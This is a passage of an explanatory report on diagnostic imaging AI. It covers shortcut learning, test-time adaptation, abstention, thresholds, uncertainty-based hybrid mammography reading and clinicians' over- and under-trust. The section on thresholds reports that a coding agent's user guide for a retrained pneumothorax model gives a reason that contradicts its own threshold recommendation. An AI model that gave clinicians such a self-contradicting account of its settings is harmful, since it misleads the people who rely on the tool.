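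The best evidence on human readers comes from Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases at three radiation doses, and two radiologists searched the images for lesions. At a little over a third of the standard dose, images made with deep learning had less noise than standard-dose images made with older software. Even so, the radiologists found only 45.1% of the lesions up to 10 mm across, compared with 79.4% on the standard-dose images. At equal doses, detection was similar with both kinds of software. In a 2024 study, *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of the two readers detected more lesions with deep learning.

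A clean-looking restored image is weak evidence that a small lesion is absent. Clinicians should know whether the tool analysed the original or the restored version, and should be able to open both if the scanner keeps them. A small finding that appears only after restoration needs confirmation from another image or test.

### Retraining on local images, and the problem of shortcuts

Distribution shift can make a model fail even on technically good images. Monfared and colleagues tested their prostate models on a public dataset from elsewhere. The area under the curve of their best balanced model fell from 0.905 to 0.494, which is no better than chance. Of two other models, one classified 72 of 76 normal images as cancer and the other missed 59 of 66 cancers. Both had done well on the team's own test images, with areas of 0.92 and 0.94. That test had only 33 images, and the two datasets stored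 images in different formats, so this is an extreme case.

Developers usually adapt a model to poor-quality images by fine-tuning it. They collect local images with confirmed diagnoses and set aside all the images from some patients for testing. They then continue training the model on the remaining images in small steps, often changing only the last layers of the network. Finally, they test the old and new versions on both the images they set aside and the original test images. They include the original test images because fine-tuning can make a model worse at analysing the kinds of images it handled well before. If there are few local images, the model may also memorise them instead of learning patterns that apply to new patients.

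Local training data can also teach the model a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the disease in the data without being a sign of it. The chest drain in X-rays of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is a standard example, and Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, measured what happens when developers remove it. A clinician pointed out the problem to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, and the agent retrained the pneumothorax model in three steps:

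1. It trained a separate model to recognise drains, because the main dataset did not record them.
2. It balanced the training images across four groups: collapsed or normal lungs, each with and without a drain.
3. It penalised the pneumothorax model for keeping internal features from which a second network could tell whether a drain was present.

After retraining, the share of the model's false alarms that were on images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. The share of its misses that were in patients without a drain fell from 84% to 32%. The table shows the area under the curve for images without drains.

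| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR, public dataset | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR, public dataset | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Hospital in Nagoya, Japan | 0.701 | 0.898 |

The improvement at outside hospitals is good evidence that the original model had relied on drains. The adapted model is still not a finished product, because at its recommended threshold it found only about 60% of collapsed lungs overall, and 55% in patients with a drain. The method also depends on someone suspecting the right shortcut. Text printed on the image or the type of scanner could also be a shortcut, and a test on images from the same archive would not reveal it. Clinicians can help by reporting what false alarms have in common, since they know which objects and markings go with which patients.

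### Adaptation during use

A new clinic rarely has enough confirmed diagnoses to fine-tune a model. Test-time adaptation does not need them, because the model adjusts its own settings as unlabelled images arrive. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared twenty such methods across seven kinds of imaging in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*.

The most common approach is to make the model's answers more confident, on the assumption that confident answers are more often right. After each batch of images, the software adjusts a small set of parameters to lower the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy measures uncertainty and is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. An even split between "tumour" and "normal" has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20.

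Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, show how this can go wrong. They trained a model on tissue images from one hospital and moved it to others, where about half of the images contained tumour. At one new hospital, adaptation raised the share of images classified as tumour from 37.2% to 47.6%, close to the true share. At another, adaptation lowered it from 15.0% to zero. The change of hospital had already moved many of the tumour images there to the "normal" side of the model's boundary, and making the model more confident moved the rest to that side too.

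Average results can hide such a collapse. Ordinary entropy adaptation raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) across all pairs of hospitals from 87.4% to 87.9%. But on a substantial share of the pairs, balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Nielen and colleagues' correction, which gives more weight to images in whichever category the model predicts less often, raised the average to 96.5% and prevented the collapses. On mammograms, it raised balanced accuracy only from 59.4% to 62.7%, still far too low for clinical use.

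The correction also may not work in screening. It gives both categories equal total weight, which suits a dataset that is half tumour, but fewer than 1% of women in breast screening have cancer. Nielen and colleagues warn that their estimate of the mix can get worse when one category is much more common than the other.

Adapting a model can change its explanations as well as its answers. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) finds that explanations shift during adaptation, and that stronger adaptation shifts them more. A clinician who has learned what a tool's heatmaps usually look like may then misread them. Clinicians should ask whether their tool is locked, meaning that the same image always produces the same output until the manufacturer releases a new version.

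### Withholding an output

When developers can't make a model reliable on certain images, they can make the tool detect those images. One way is to add a quality estimator, which many of the quality gates in eye screening use. Experts grade several thousand photographs for focus, lighting and coverage, and a second model learns to reproduce their grades. The estimator detects faults that people notice, but it also makes errors, and its grades may not match how well the main model handles an image. Developers can reduce this mismatch by training the estimator to predict the main model's errors instead of the experts' grades.

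A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an image lies from the training data. The main model turns each image into a list of numbers describing its features, and the developer stores the lists for the training images. The detector raises a warning if the distance between a new image's list and the stored ones is greater than for, say, 99% of the training images. It should catch a knee X-ray sent to a chest tool, and perhaps images from a new camera.

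With that limit, about 10 in every 1,000 ordinary images would also trigger a warning. Subtle changes, such as a different stain in the pathology laboratory, are harder to catch. The model may also score an unusual image correctly, and it may miss a tiny lesion in an image that looks typical. The absence of a warning shows only that the image resembles the training data in the features the detector measures.

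With abstention, the tool withholds its answer on the cases where the model is least confident. This lowers the error rate among the rest but leaves more cases for people to assess. In this invented example, a tool that answers all 1,000 images makes 100 errors.

| Images withheld | Errors avoided | Images answered | Errors remaining | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
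| The 200 least confident | 60 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| The 400 least confident | 80 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |

The benefit of withholding images depends on how well low confidence predicts mistakes. Withholding 200 images at random would avoid only about 20 errors and leave the error rate at 10%. The gain also shrinks with each further group withheld. The first 200 images contained 60 errors and the next 200 only 20, although each group gives readers the same number of extra cases. Researchers have also used uncertainty to decide which mammograms a person must read.

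Manufacturers should report the share of cases a tool answers together with its error rate, because a tool can achieve a low error rate by answering only easy cases, or answer every case but make many errors. They should also report misses and false alarms separately. In the earlier screening example, a tool that never raised an alert would be wrong only 0.6% of the time, but it would miss every positive case. Abstaining when confidence is low does not protect against confident errors. The collapsed tissue model called every tumour normal after adaptation had pushed it towards confident answers, so a confidence limit could have let most of those errors through.

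### What a lower threshold can and cannot do

A clinic whose images have become blurred may be tempted simply to lower the tool's threshold. Suppose the tool examines 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. On sharp images, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 92%. Blur hides some signs of disease, so sensitivity falls to 78% while specificity stays the same. Lowering the threshold restores sensitivity to 90% but cuts specificity to 84%.

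| | Missed patients | False alarms | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images, original threshold | 5 | 76 | 45 of 121 (37%) |
| Blurred images, original threshold | 11 | 76 | 39 of 115 (34%) |
| Blurred images, lower threshold | 5 | 152 | 45 of 197 (23%) |

With the lower threshold, the model finds six more patients but raises 76 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra patient. That may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a second eye examination, but less so if it leads to a biopsy. Lowering the threshold has not restored the model's ability to separate diseased from healthy patients. If the cause is a dirty lens, cleaning it would restore both figures. The clinic would then have to return the threshold to its original setting to avoid unnecessary alarms on sharp images.

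Changing the threshold cannot fix a model that can no longer tell positive images from negative ones. On the outside prostate dataset, Monfared and colleagues lowered the thresholds of two simpler models and raised sensitivity to about 78%, but specificity dropped to between 13% and 22%. This is no better than raising alerts at random on 78% of images.

A threshold that suits one hospital may also be wrong for another. Zhao and colleagues built a second model to detect small pneumothoraces at the top of the lung. At its standard threshold, it raised false alerts on 1.71% of normal lung tops in Nagoya and 2.59% in Aachen, Germany. A stricter threshold cut these figures to 0.67% and 0.71%, but risked missing more pneumothoraces.

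The reason given for a setting is also worth checking. In its user guide for the drain-corrected model, the coding agent recommends a threshold that favours specificity, on the grounds that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm. That is a reason to favour sensitivity instead.

Before changing a threshold, a clinic needs enough confirmed local cases to be sure that sensitivity has fallen. With 50 diseased patients, a measured sensitivity of 90% is compatible with a true value from about 79% to 96%, and a measured 78% with one from about 65% to 87%. These ranges overlap, so a drop from 90% to 78% between two groups of 50 could be partly or wholly due to chance.

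### Who may change an authorised tool

A hospital may normally change only the settings that the manufacturer's instructions leave open to users, which may include the threshold. If it retrains the model, adds a restoration step that the manufacturer has not tested, or uses the tool on a new group of patients, both American and European rules can treat the hospital as a manufacturer, with the legal duties that follow. European law also lets hospitals make devices for their own use, but under strict conditions.

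In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change to a model that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it can document smaller changes in its own files. Since December 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, a plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a retinal tool on images from two new cameras and release the new version without another application, provided that sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test images stay above stated limits. The ordinary rules apply if the new version fails those tests or the manufacturer wants to make a change outside the plan.

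In the European Union, an independent certification organisation called a notified body assesses most software of this kind, and the manufacturer generally has to return to it before making a significant change. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the American plan. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the manufacturer described in the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment under that Act. The separate rules for medical devices still apply.

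Approving an update does not prepare readers for it. In the threshold example, readers who had learned that about one alert in three was correct would now find that fewer than one in four were. If nobody told them, they might think the tool had broken and start dismissing its alerts, including the six extra correct ones.

An update that improves a model can cause the same problem. Readers using the original pneumothorax model would have been right to distrust alerts on images with a drain and to search hardest in patients without one. After retraining, distrusting those alerts would lead them to reject more alerts that are correct. Searching hardest in patients without a drain would lead them to pay less attention to patients with one, in whom the model now misses a larger share of cases.

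Users therefore need to know the date and version of an update, what the manufacturer changed, how many alerts to expect, and which kinds of error have become more or less common. A short retraining session can show readers the old and new outputs side by side for the same cases, especially those where the two versions disagree. The clinic also has to monitor the tool's results after the update, because the manufacturer's test images may not resemble the clinic's.

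## Judging a borderline case with the tool's output

Even with a good image and a well-adapted model, some scores fall close to the threshold. In these cases, an alert or the lack of one is weak evidence. The clinician must estimate how much the output changes the chance of disease, and decide whether the resulting chance is high enough to act on.

### Three kinds of borderline case

A case may be borderline because its score is near the threshold, because the model is uncertain, or because experts disagree. If the score is near the threshold, a slightly different threshold would have reversed the output. If the model is uncertain, the score may be unreliable wherever the threshold lies. If experts disagree, a second reader may settle the question or only add another opinion.

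Three mammograms from a Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues show how poorly these categories can match. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes them. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale that runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with 0 for an examination that needs more images. All three women had cancer, but their scores were too low for the tool to recall them.

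| Woman's age | The two radiologists' categories | Tool's score, out of 100 | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0 and 0 | 40 | 0.86, uncertain |
| 63 | 4 and 4 | 44 | 0.98, uncertain |
| 52 | 1 and 4 | 30 | 0.57, certain |

The radiologists agreed about the two older women, for whom the model's output was uncertain. They disagreed about the youngest woman, and the model's output for her was certain but wrong.

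Across the whole study, radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the model's output was uncertain, according to Verboom, quoted by Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) found that a different model's uncertainty resembled radiologists' uncertainty in some cases and differed in others.

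The same mismatch can occur in other fields. RetinaLyze, the retinal tool that counts red spots, gives a yellow result for three spots and a red result for four. An eye with three spots is just below the threshold for a red result, yet eye specialists might all agree about it. In prostate cancer, the grade depends partly on which of two gland patterns takes up more of the tumour. When the amounts are nearly equal, two pathologists can see the same glands and report different grades. A model trained on only one pathologist's grades might show no uncertainty about such a case.

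### Why a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of disease

A manufacturer can put scores on any scale, as long as higher numbers mean greater suspicion. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram with a risk score of 10 went to a consensus meeting, but the score did not mean a 10% chance of cancer.

Finding out what a score means requires counting how many patients with that score turned out to have the disease. The table divides the invented screening round from earlier, in which 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The threshold is now 85.

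| Score | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 (alert) | 45 | 663 | 6.4% | 11 |
| 85–89 (alert) | 6 | 331 | 1.8% | 3 |
| 80–84 (no alert) | 3 | 249 | 1.2% | 2 |
| Below 80 (no alert) | 6 | 8,697 | 0.07% | 0.1 |

A woman with a score of 87 is in a band of 337 women, 6 of whom have cancer, so her chance of having cancer is 1.8%. A reader who knew only that about 5% of alerts are correct would overestimate her chance, because that average includes the women who scored above 90. A woman just below the threshold has a 1.2% chance, so the alert marks a small difference in risk between the two.

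The last column lets a reader apply the score to other patients. The likelihood ratio of a score band is the share of diseased patients who score in it, divided by the share of healthy patients who do. For scores from 85 to 89, that is 10% of the women with cancer divided by 3.3% of the women without it, or 3. The reader then multiplies the odds of disease before the test by this ratio:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

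Odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. Suppose a woman's family history puts her chance of cancer at 2% before the mammogram. Her odds are 2/98, or 0.020. A score that multiplies the odds by 3 raises them to 0.061, a chance of about 6%. Another woman has a new lump, and her doctor puts the chance of cancer at 30%. The same score raises her odds from 0.43 to 1.29, and her chance to about 56%.

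The ratio may differ between clinics. Cancers that cause a lump tend to be larger than those found by screening, so more of them may score above 90 and fewer in the band below. Readers should use ratios from patients like their own, if the manufacturer or the clinic can supply them. Without such figures, they can remember that a score just above the threshold is much weaker evidence than the average alert.

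### How likely is likely enough

A chance of 6% does not yet tell the reader what to do. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the woman has cancer, C_FN the harm of sending home a woman with cancer (a false negative), and C_FP the harm of recalling a healthy one (a false positive). Sending her home has an expected harm of p × C_FN, and recalling her has one of (1 − p) × C_FP. Recall is the better choice when

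p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The woman with a family history has a 6% chance, just above the threshold. The woman from the ordinary screening round has the same score but a 1.8% chance, so the score alone does not justify recalling her. The tool still raises an alert for both because it applies the same threshold to every woman's score.

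The figure of 19 is a value judgment, and readers differ on it. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a needless recall should recall the patient when the probability of disease reaches 10%. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that thresholds vary between readers, with how common the disease is, and with the costs and benefits readers have in mind. Two radiologists may agree about what an image shows and still disagree about whether to recall the patient. A clinic that wants consistent decisions therefore has to discuss openly how much worse a miss is than a needless recall.

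The formula also assumes only two choices. Short-term follow-up is a third, and it changes the calculation because a cancer that is present will probably be found some months late, which is usually less harmful than missing it. BI-RADS category 3 covers this option. It applies to findings with no more than a 2% chance of cancer, and the recommendation is repeat imaging after about six months instead of a biopsy.

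### The reader and the tool look at the same image

When a reader finds a shadow suspicious and the tool gives it a high score, the two findings are not separate pieces of evidence, because both come from the same pixels. The reader and the tool will both easily detect a large, dense tumour, and both may miss a faint one in dense tissue. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would be correct only if, among women with cancer and again among women without it, the reader's impression gave no clue to the tool's score.

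Mastrianni and colleagues measured this overlap in two collections of mammograms. In one from Emory University in Atlanta, the correlation between radiologists' assessments and a model's scores was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for images without. In the other, from Stockholm, the correlations with a commercial tool's scores were 0.67 and 0.07. The Stockholm figures are rough because the radiologists recorded only yes or no. Calculations that assumed no correlation matched the observed results less well than those that included it.

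The low correlation among healthy women means that readers and tools mostly raise different false alarms, so a second opinion can remove many of them. Their missed cancers overlap much more, which weakens the usual argument that clinicians and tools should be paired because they make different mistakes.

Suppose a reader and a tool each find 70% of cancers and each wrongly flag 10% of healthy women. If their errors were independent, both would miss 30% × 30%, or 9%, of cancers. A correlation of 0.40 would raise that to 17.4%. The table applies the Emory correlations to a woman whose chance of cancer was 2% beforehand.

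| | If independent | With the Emory correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that both miss, out of 1,000 | 90 | 174 |
| Healthy women whom both flag, out of 1,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Chance of cancer if both flag her | 50% | 39% |
| Chance of cancer if neither flags her | 0.23% | 0.43% |

Multiplying makes the reader too sure, whether the results point to cancer or to its absence. The error is more dangerous when the reader and the tool agree that a woman is healthy, because nearly twice as many cancers remain as the reader would expect.

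Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists make this mistake. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without a model's output and with or without the patient's clinical history. The model, CheXpert, from 2019, came closer than 78% of the radiologists to the reference standard, the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

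Seeing the model's output did not improve the radiologists' answers on average. It helped when the model was confident a disease was absent, but made their answers worse when the model's probability was in the middle of the range. The clinical history, which the model had not received, brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the reference standard.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader, using an equation for the odds after seeing the output:

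log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the output) + d × log(odds from the reader's own evidence)

An ideal reader gives both terms full weight, so b and d equal 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the output adds to the reader's own evidence. The radiologists gave the output too little weight and used a likelihood ratio calculated as if the output were independent of their own impression.

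Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that ignoring the overlap between the output and the reader's own evidence can leave the reader worse off than having no output, whereas giving the output too little weight cannot do so by itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a purely theoretical model, in which an informative output sometimes makes decisions worse because people misjudge how much it depends on evidence they already have.

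Telling clinicians to trust the tool more would therefore correct only one of the two errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the recommendations too little weight. It cites another team's finding that, among people of equal ability, the value of AI assistance depends on how well they judge their own ability.

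Readers cannot work out at the workstation exactly how much the tool's output overlaps with their own reading, but they can mostly judge this by asking whether the output points to something new. If the tool marks a shadow that the reader has already examined and judged benign, the mark adds little. If it marks a spot that the reader had not noticed, the reader has to examine and judge it. Symptoms and family history are more useful for resolving doubt than another assessment of the same image, because they come from outside it.

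### When the tool reports its own uncertainty

Some tools could also show the reader how far to rely on a score. Verboom and colleagues tested this on about 41,500 screening examinations of some 15,500 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Their model finds suspicious regions, estimates the probability of cancer in each, and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the examination.

The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty, according to the trade report *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, in which the software analyses a region many times with random parts of the network switched off and records how much the answers vary. Others used only the model's probability. The best measure was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. Measured in bits (using logarithms to base 2), the entropy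 of a choice between two answers runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split, so a clear "cancer" and a clear "no cancer" both have low entropy. If the researchers used this scale, the entropy of 0.57 for the 52-year-old woman corresponds to a probability of about 13% for her most suspicious region, although her examination scored 30.

The researchers then applied a hybrid reading rule with two cut-offs, one for uncertainty and one for the score. If the uncertainty was above its cut-off, two radiologists read the mammogram, whatever the score. If it was below, recall depended only on the score. The researchers chose the cut-offs using data from half of the women and tested the rule on the other half.

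| Strategy | Examinations that radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Hybrid rule with uncertainty | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| Hybrid rule with the score only | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
| Tool alone | 0% | 52.8 | Similar |

The uncertainty measure accounted for most of the reduction in radiologists' reading. Without it, a rule that sent radiologists only the highest-scoring examinations had to send them 91.1% of all examinations to match double reading.

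The model's area under the curve was 0.96 on the examinations where it was certain and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. On the uncertain examinations, it found fewer cancers than the radiologists did at the same specificity. On the certain ones, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. Based on the published rates, the certain group contained only about 77 cancers, so the gap is about three women and the study could not show that the two sensitivities were equal.

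There were cancers among the "certain" examinations too, 9.8 per 1,000 compared with 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain ones. The hybrid rule missed one cancer that the radiologists had found at screening, that of the 52-year-old woman. No radiologist would have seen her mammogram under the rule. At the actual screening, the first radiologist saw nothing, the second noticed suspicious calcifications, and an arbitrator recalled her. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

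The tool alone would also have decided 19% of the recalls. Verboom told RSNA that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The researchers suggest a more cautious rule, quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, under which the tool decides alone only when both the score and the uncertainty are low, and radiologists read everything else.

The study reused old readings, so it could not show how radiologists would read if they saw mainly uncertain cases. The readings all came from one screening unit with one make of mammography machine. The study did not measure reading time, and reading 38% fewer examinations may save less than 38% of the time if the remaining ones are harder. Verboom said in an interview with AJMC (2025) that the figures would probably differ in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads alone.

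A low uncertainty figure is also only as reliable as the model that produces it. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, a study of liver cancer screening, two of the four strategies made about 500 errors each. The median entropy of those errors was 0.094 bits, which in a choice between two answers means about 99% confidence in the wrong one.

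A team that included the Harvard radiologist Manisha Bahl has tried showing radiologists when the software is uncertain, instead of using that uncertainty to divide up the work. Hall (2026) describes the results in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. The team presented them at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026. The software puts each mammogram in one of three zones. A positive output is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and a negative output is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the software advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

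Average sensitivity was 61.7% without a tool, 73.3% with a standard tool and 95% with the three zones, although the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. Negative predictive value rose from 66.4% without a tool to 71.1% with a standard tool and 94.6% with the zones. Specificity, positive predictive value and the area under the curve did not differ statistically significantly.

These figures cannot describe ordinary screening. A reader who sent every woman home in the invented screening round would have a negative predictive value of 99.4%, so a value of 66.4% means a large share of the test cases were cancers. Readers may also have become more willing to call an image positive without getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. That would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but a small study could easily miss the drop in specificity. Bahl says larger studies with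 more varied patients are needed.

### Rules that choose between the tool and the clinician

Sending uncertain cases to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better on them than the tool. If a tool is wrong on 30% of some group of images and clinicians are wrong on 35%, handing the images over adds errors. Researchers have therefore developed methods for "learning to defer". They train a rule on cases for which they know the correct diagnosis, the tool's answer and the clinicians' answers. The rule predicts whether the tool or the clinician is more likely to be right about a new image and assigns the case accordingly.

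Agarwal and colleagues worked out such a rule for their chest X-rays. For each value of the model's output, it chooses between the model alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the output. The best choice is the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = (value of avoiding a miss × expected diagnostic loss) + cost of the radiologist's time

The expected loss also counts each false alarm as a fraction of a miss. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the model alone. The rule assigned few patients to a radiologist with the model's output, because the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence badly. If they had combined them correctly, it would have assigned many more patients this way. The finding therefore supports better training as much as it supports keeping radiologists and the model separate. The result was calculated from experimental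 readings, and the study did not test the rule in a clinic. The rule would probably assign a larger share of cases to a model more accurate than CheXpert.

Deferral rules can also overlook what the clinician knows about a particular patient. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* criticises one approach for assuming that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability the AI gives. A radiologist who knows that a woman had surgery at the site of a shadow is much more likely to be right than the tool's output suggests.

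The simplest rule is to dismiss every examination that scores below a limit and have a radiologist read the rest. *TRUST* (2026) develops a method of this kind for mammograms and cites a framework by Bernstein and colleagues for choosing the limit by weighing the work saved against the cancers missed. Mastrianni and colleagues calculated the effect of such a rule in their two collections. In the Stockholm collection, a limit that dismissed half of the healthy women would have raised a single radiologist's specificity by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on breast density, and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 points.

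At Emory, with a weaker model and a stricter limit that dismissed 70% of healthy cases, specificity would have risen from 76.8% to 93.4%, but sensitivity would have fallen sharply, from 76.3% to 62.2%. Both calculations assume that radiologists would judge the remaining images as before. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, since radiologists change their thresholds when disease becomes more or less common among the cases they see.

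### How residents revised their answers

Most tools in use leave the decision to the reader, and beginners are unsure about the most cases. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied ten radiology residents in Romania with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. Each resident read 112 mammography examinations without a tool and gave every breast a BI-RADS category and a confidence rating, both from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with their own first answers and the output of a commercial tool, BreastView, and could change either rating. This produced 2,230 pairs of readings.

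The residents changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. The changes followed the output closely.

| Tool's output | Readings | Category raised | Category lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 |

The residents revised the category more often when they had been less sure. They did so in 27.0% of readings with a confidence of 2, but in only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. This is sensible if low confidence marks the cases where a reader needs help, but a reader is also least able to recognise a wrong output in those cases.

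Of the 216 changes of category, 131 moved towards the category that two experts had agreed on and 80 moved away from it. Of the breasts that the experts placed in category 4 or 5, the share that the residents also placed in those categories rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms by the same standard. Exact agreement with the experts barely changed, going from 46.6% to 47.6%. The standard was expert opinion, not biopsy, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible.

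Confidence rose much more than agreement did. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. The residents changed only their confidence in 325 readings, and in 83.4% of these they said they did so because they trusted the tool over their first judgment. When they changed the category, they gave that reason in 32.4% of cases, and in 36.6% they said the tool had shown them something they had overlooked.

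A resident who notices an overlooked finding has new evidence from the image, but one who feels surer because the tool agrees may be counting the same evidence twice. The tool had also analysed only the ordinary mammograms, while the residents could also look at tomosynthesis, a series of thin X-ray slices through the breast. A negative result from the tool was therefore based on fewer images than the residents had available.

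The study had no group that read the images a second time without the tool, so some of the changes may have come from the second look alone. Seeing their first answers probably also made the residents less willing to change them.

### A procedure for the borderline case

The steps below use a mammogram as the example. The studies described here tested some of them separately, but none tested the whole sequence.

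1. Record your own finding before opening the output: where it is, which category it belongs to, and how confident you are on a scale of 1 to 5. The Romanian study shows that low confidence predicts a change of mind. It did not test whether writing the rating down leads to better decisions, so this step rests mainly on expert advice.

2. Compare the score with the threshold and check any uncertainty warning. Treat scores just above and just below the threshold alike, which follows from the arithmetic of score bands. If the tool reports that it is uncertain, give more weight to your own reading. Verboom and colleagues' results on old examinations support this, as do the early results from Bahl's team.

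3. Look at what the tool marked. Change your category only if you can point to a feature of the image that justifies it. A heatmap can show where to look, but it does not confirm that the score is right. The advice fits the residents' results, though nobody in that study tested it as a rule.

4. Consider the patient's risk before the test, including age, symptoms and family history. The evidence is strongest here, because Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether radiologists received the clinical history and found that it improved their answers.

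5. Compare earlier images. A shadow that has not changed for several years is less worrying than a new one, and the tool may have analysed only the current examination. This is long-standing radiological practice, which these studies did not test in combination with a tool.

6. Choose an action. Recall the woman if her chance of cancer is above the action threshold. If one specific test, such as an ultrasound scan of a possible cyst, would settle the question, order that test. Short follow-up suits a finding that is probably benign and would do little harm if it turned out to be cancer six months later. Ask a second reader when the doubt is about what the image shows, and let that person read it before hearing your opinion or seeing the score. Programmes with double reading already send disagreements to an arbitrator. The choice between the other actions rests on clinical guidelines and expert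 judgment.

Suppose a woman with no symptoms or family history has a score of 86, one point above the threshold. The reader had already noticed a small, vague density and given it a confidence of 2. The tool has marked the same place, but this adds little, and at her level of risk the score alone means about a 2% chance of cancer. If the density looks the same on mammograms from two and four years ago, the reader can reasonably return her to routine screening. If it is new, the reader should recall her.

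## What happens when clinicians trust a tool too much or too little

Even after weighing a borderline case carefully, a clinician must accept or reject the tool's output, and either choice can be a mistake. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly by asking clinicians to read old images whose diagnoses the researchers already knew.

### The four outcomes

| | Reader follows the output | Reader rejects the output |
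|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct decision, with or without the tool's help | Under-trust: the reader dismisses a true alert, or recalls a healthy patient who had no alert |
| Output is wrong | Over-trust: the reader accepts a false alert, or misses disease because no alert appeared | Correct decision, despite the tool |

Clinicians can trust a tool too much by accepting a false alert or by accepting its failure to flag an abnormality. Accepting a false alert leads to a needless recall, scan or biopsy, but the extra tests usually expose the mistake within weeks. A missed abnormality leads to no tests, so the mistake takes longer to come to light. Without an alert, the tool also gives the reader no particular spot to examine and judge.

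A reader who agrees with a tool's wrong output did not necessarily rely on it. Someone who misses a faint cancer that the tool did not flag might have missed it without the tool. To tell whether the tool influenced the decision, researchers need to know what readers decide about the same images without it.

### Wrong categories and false marks

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, although the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the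 share of mammograms that each group categorized correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

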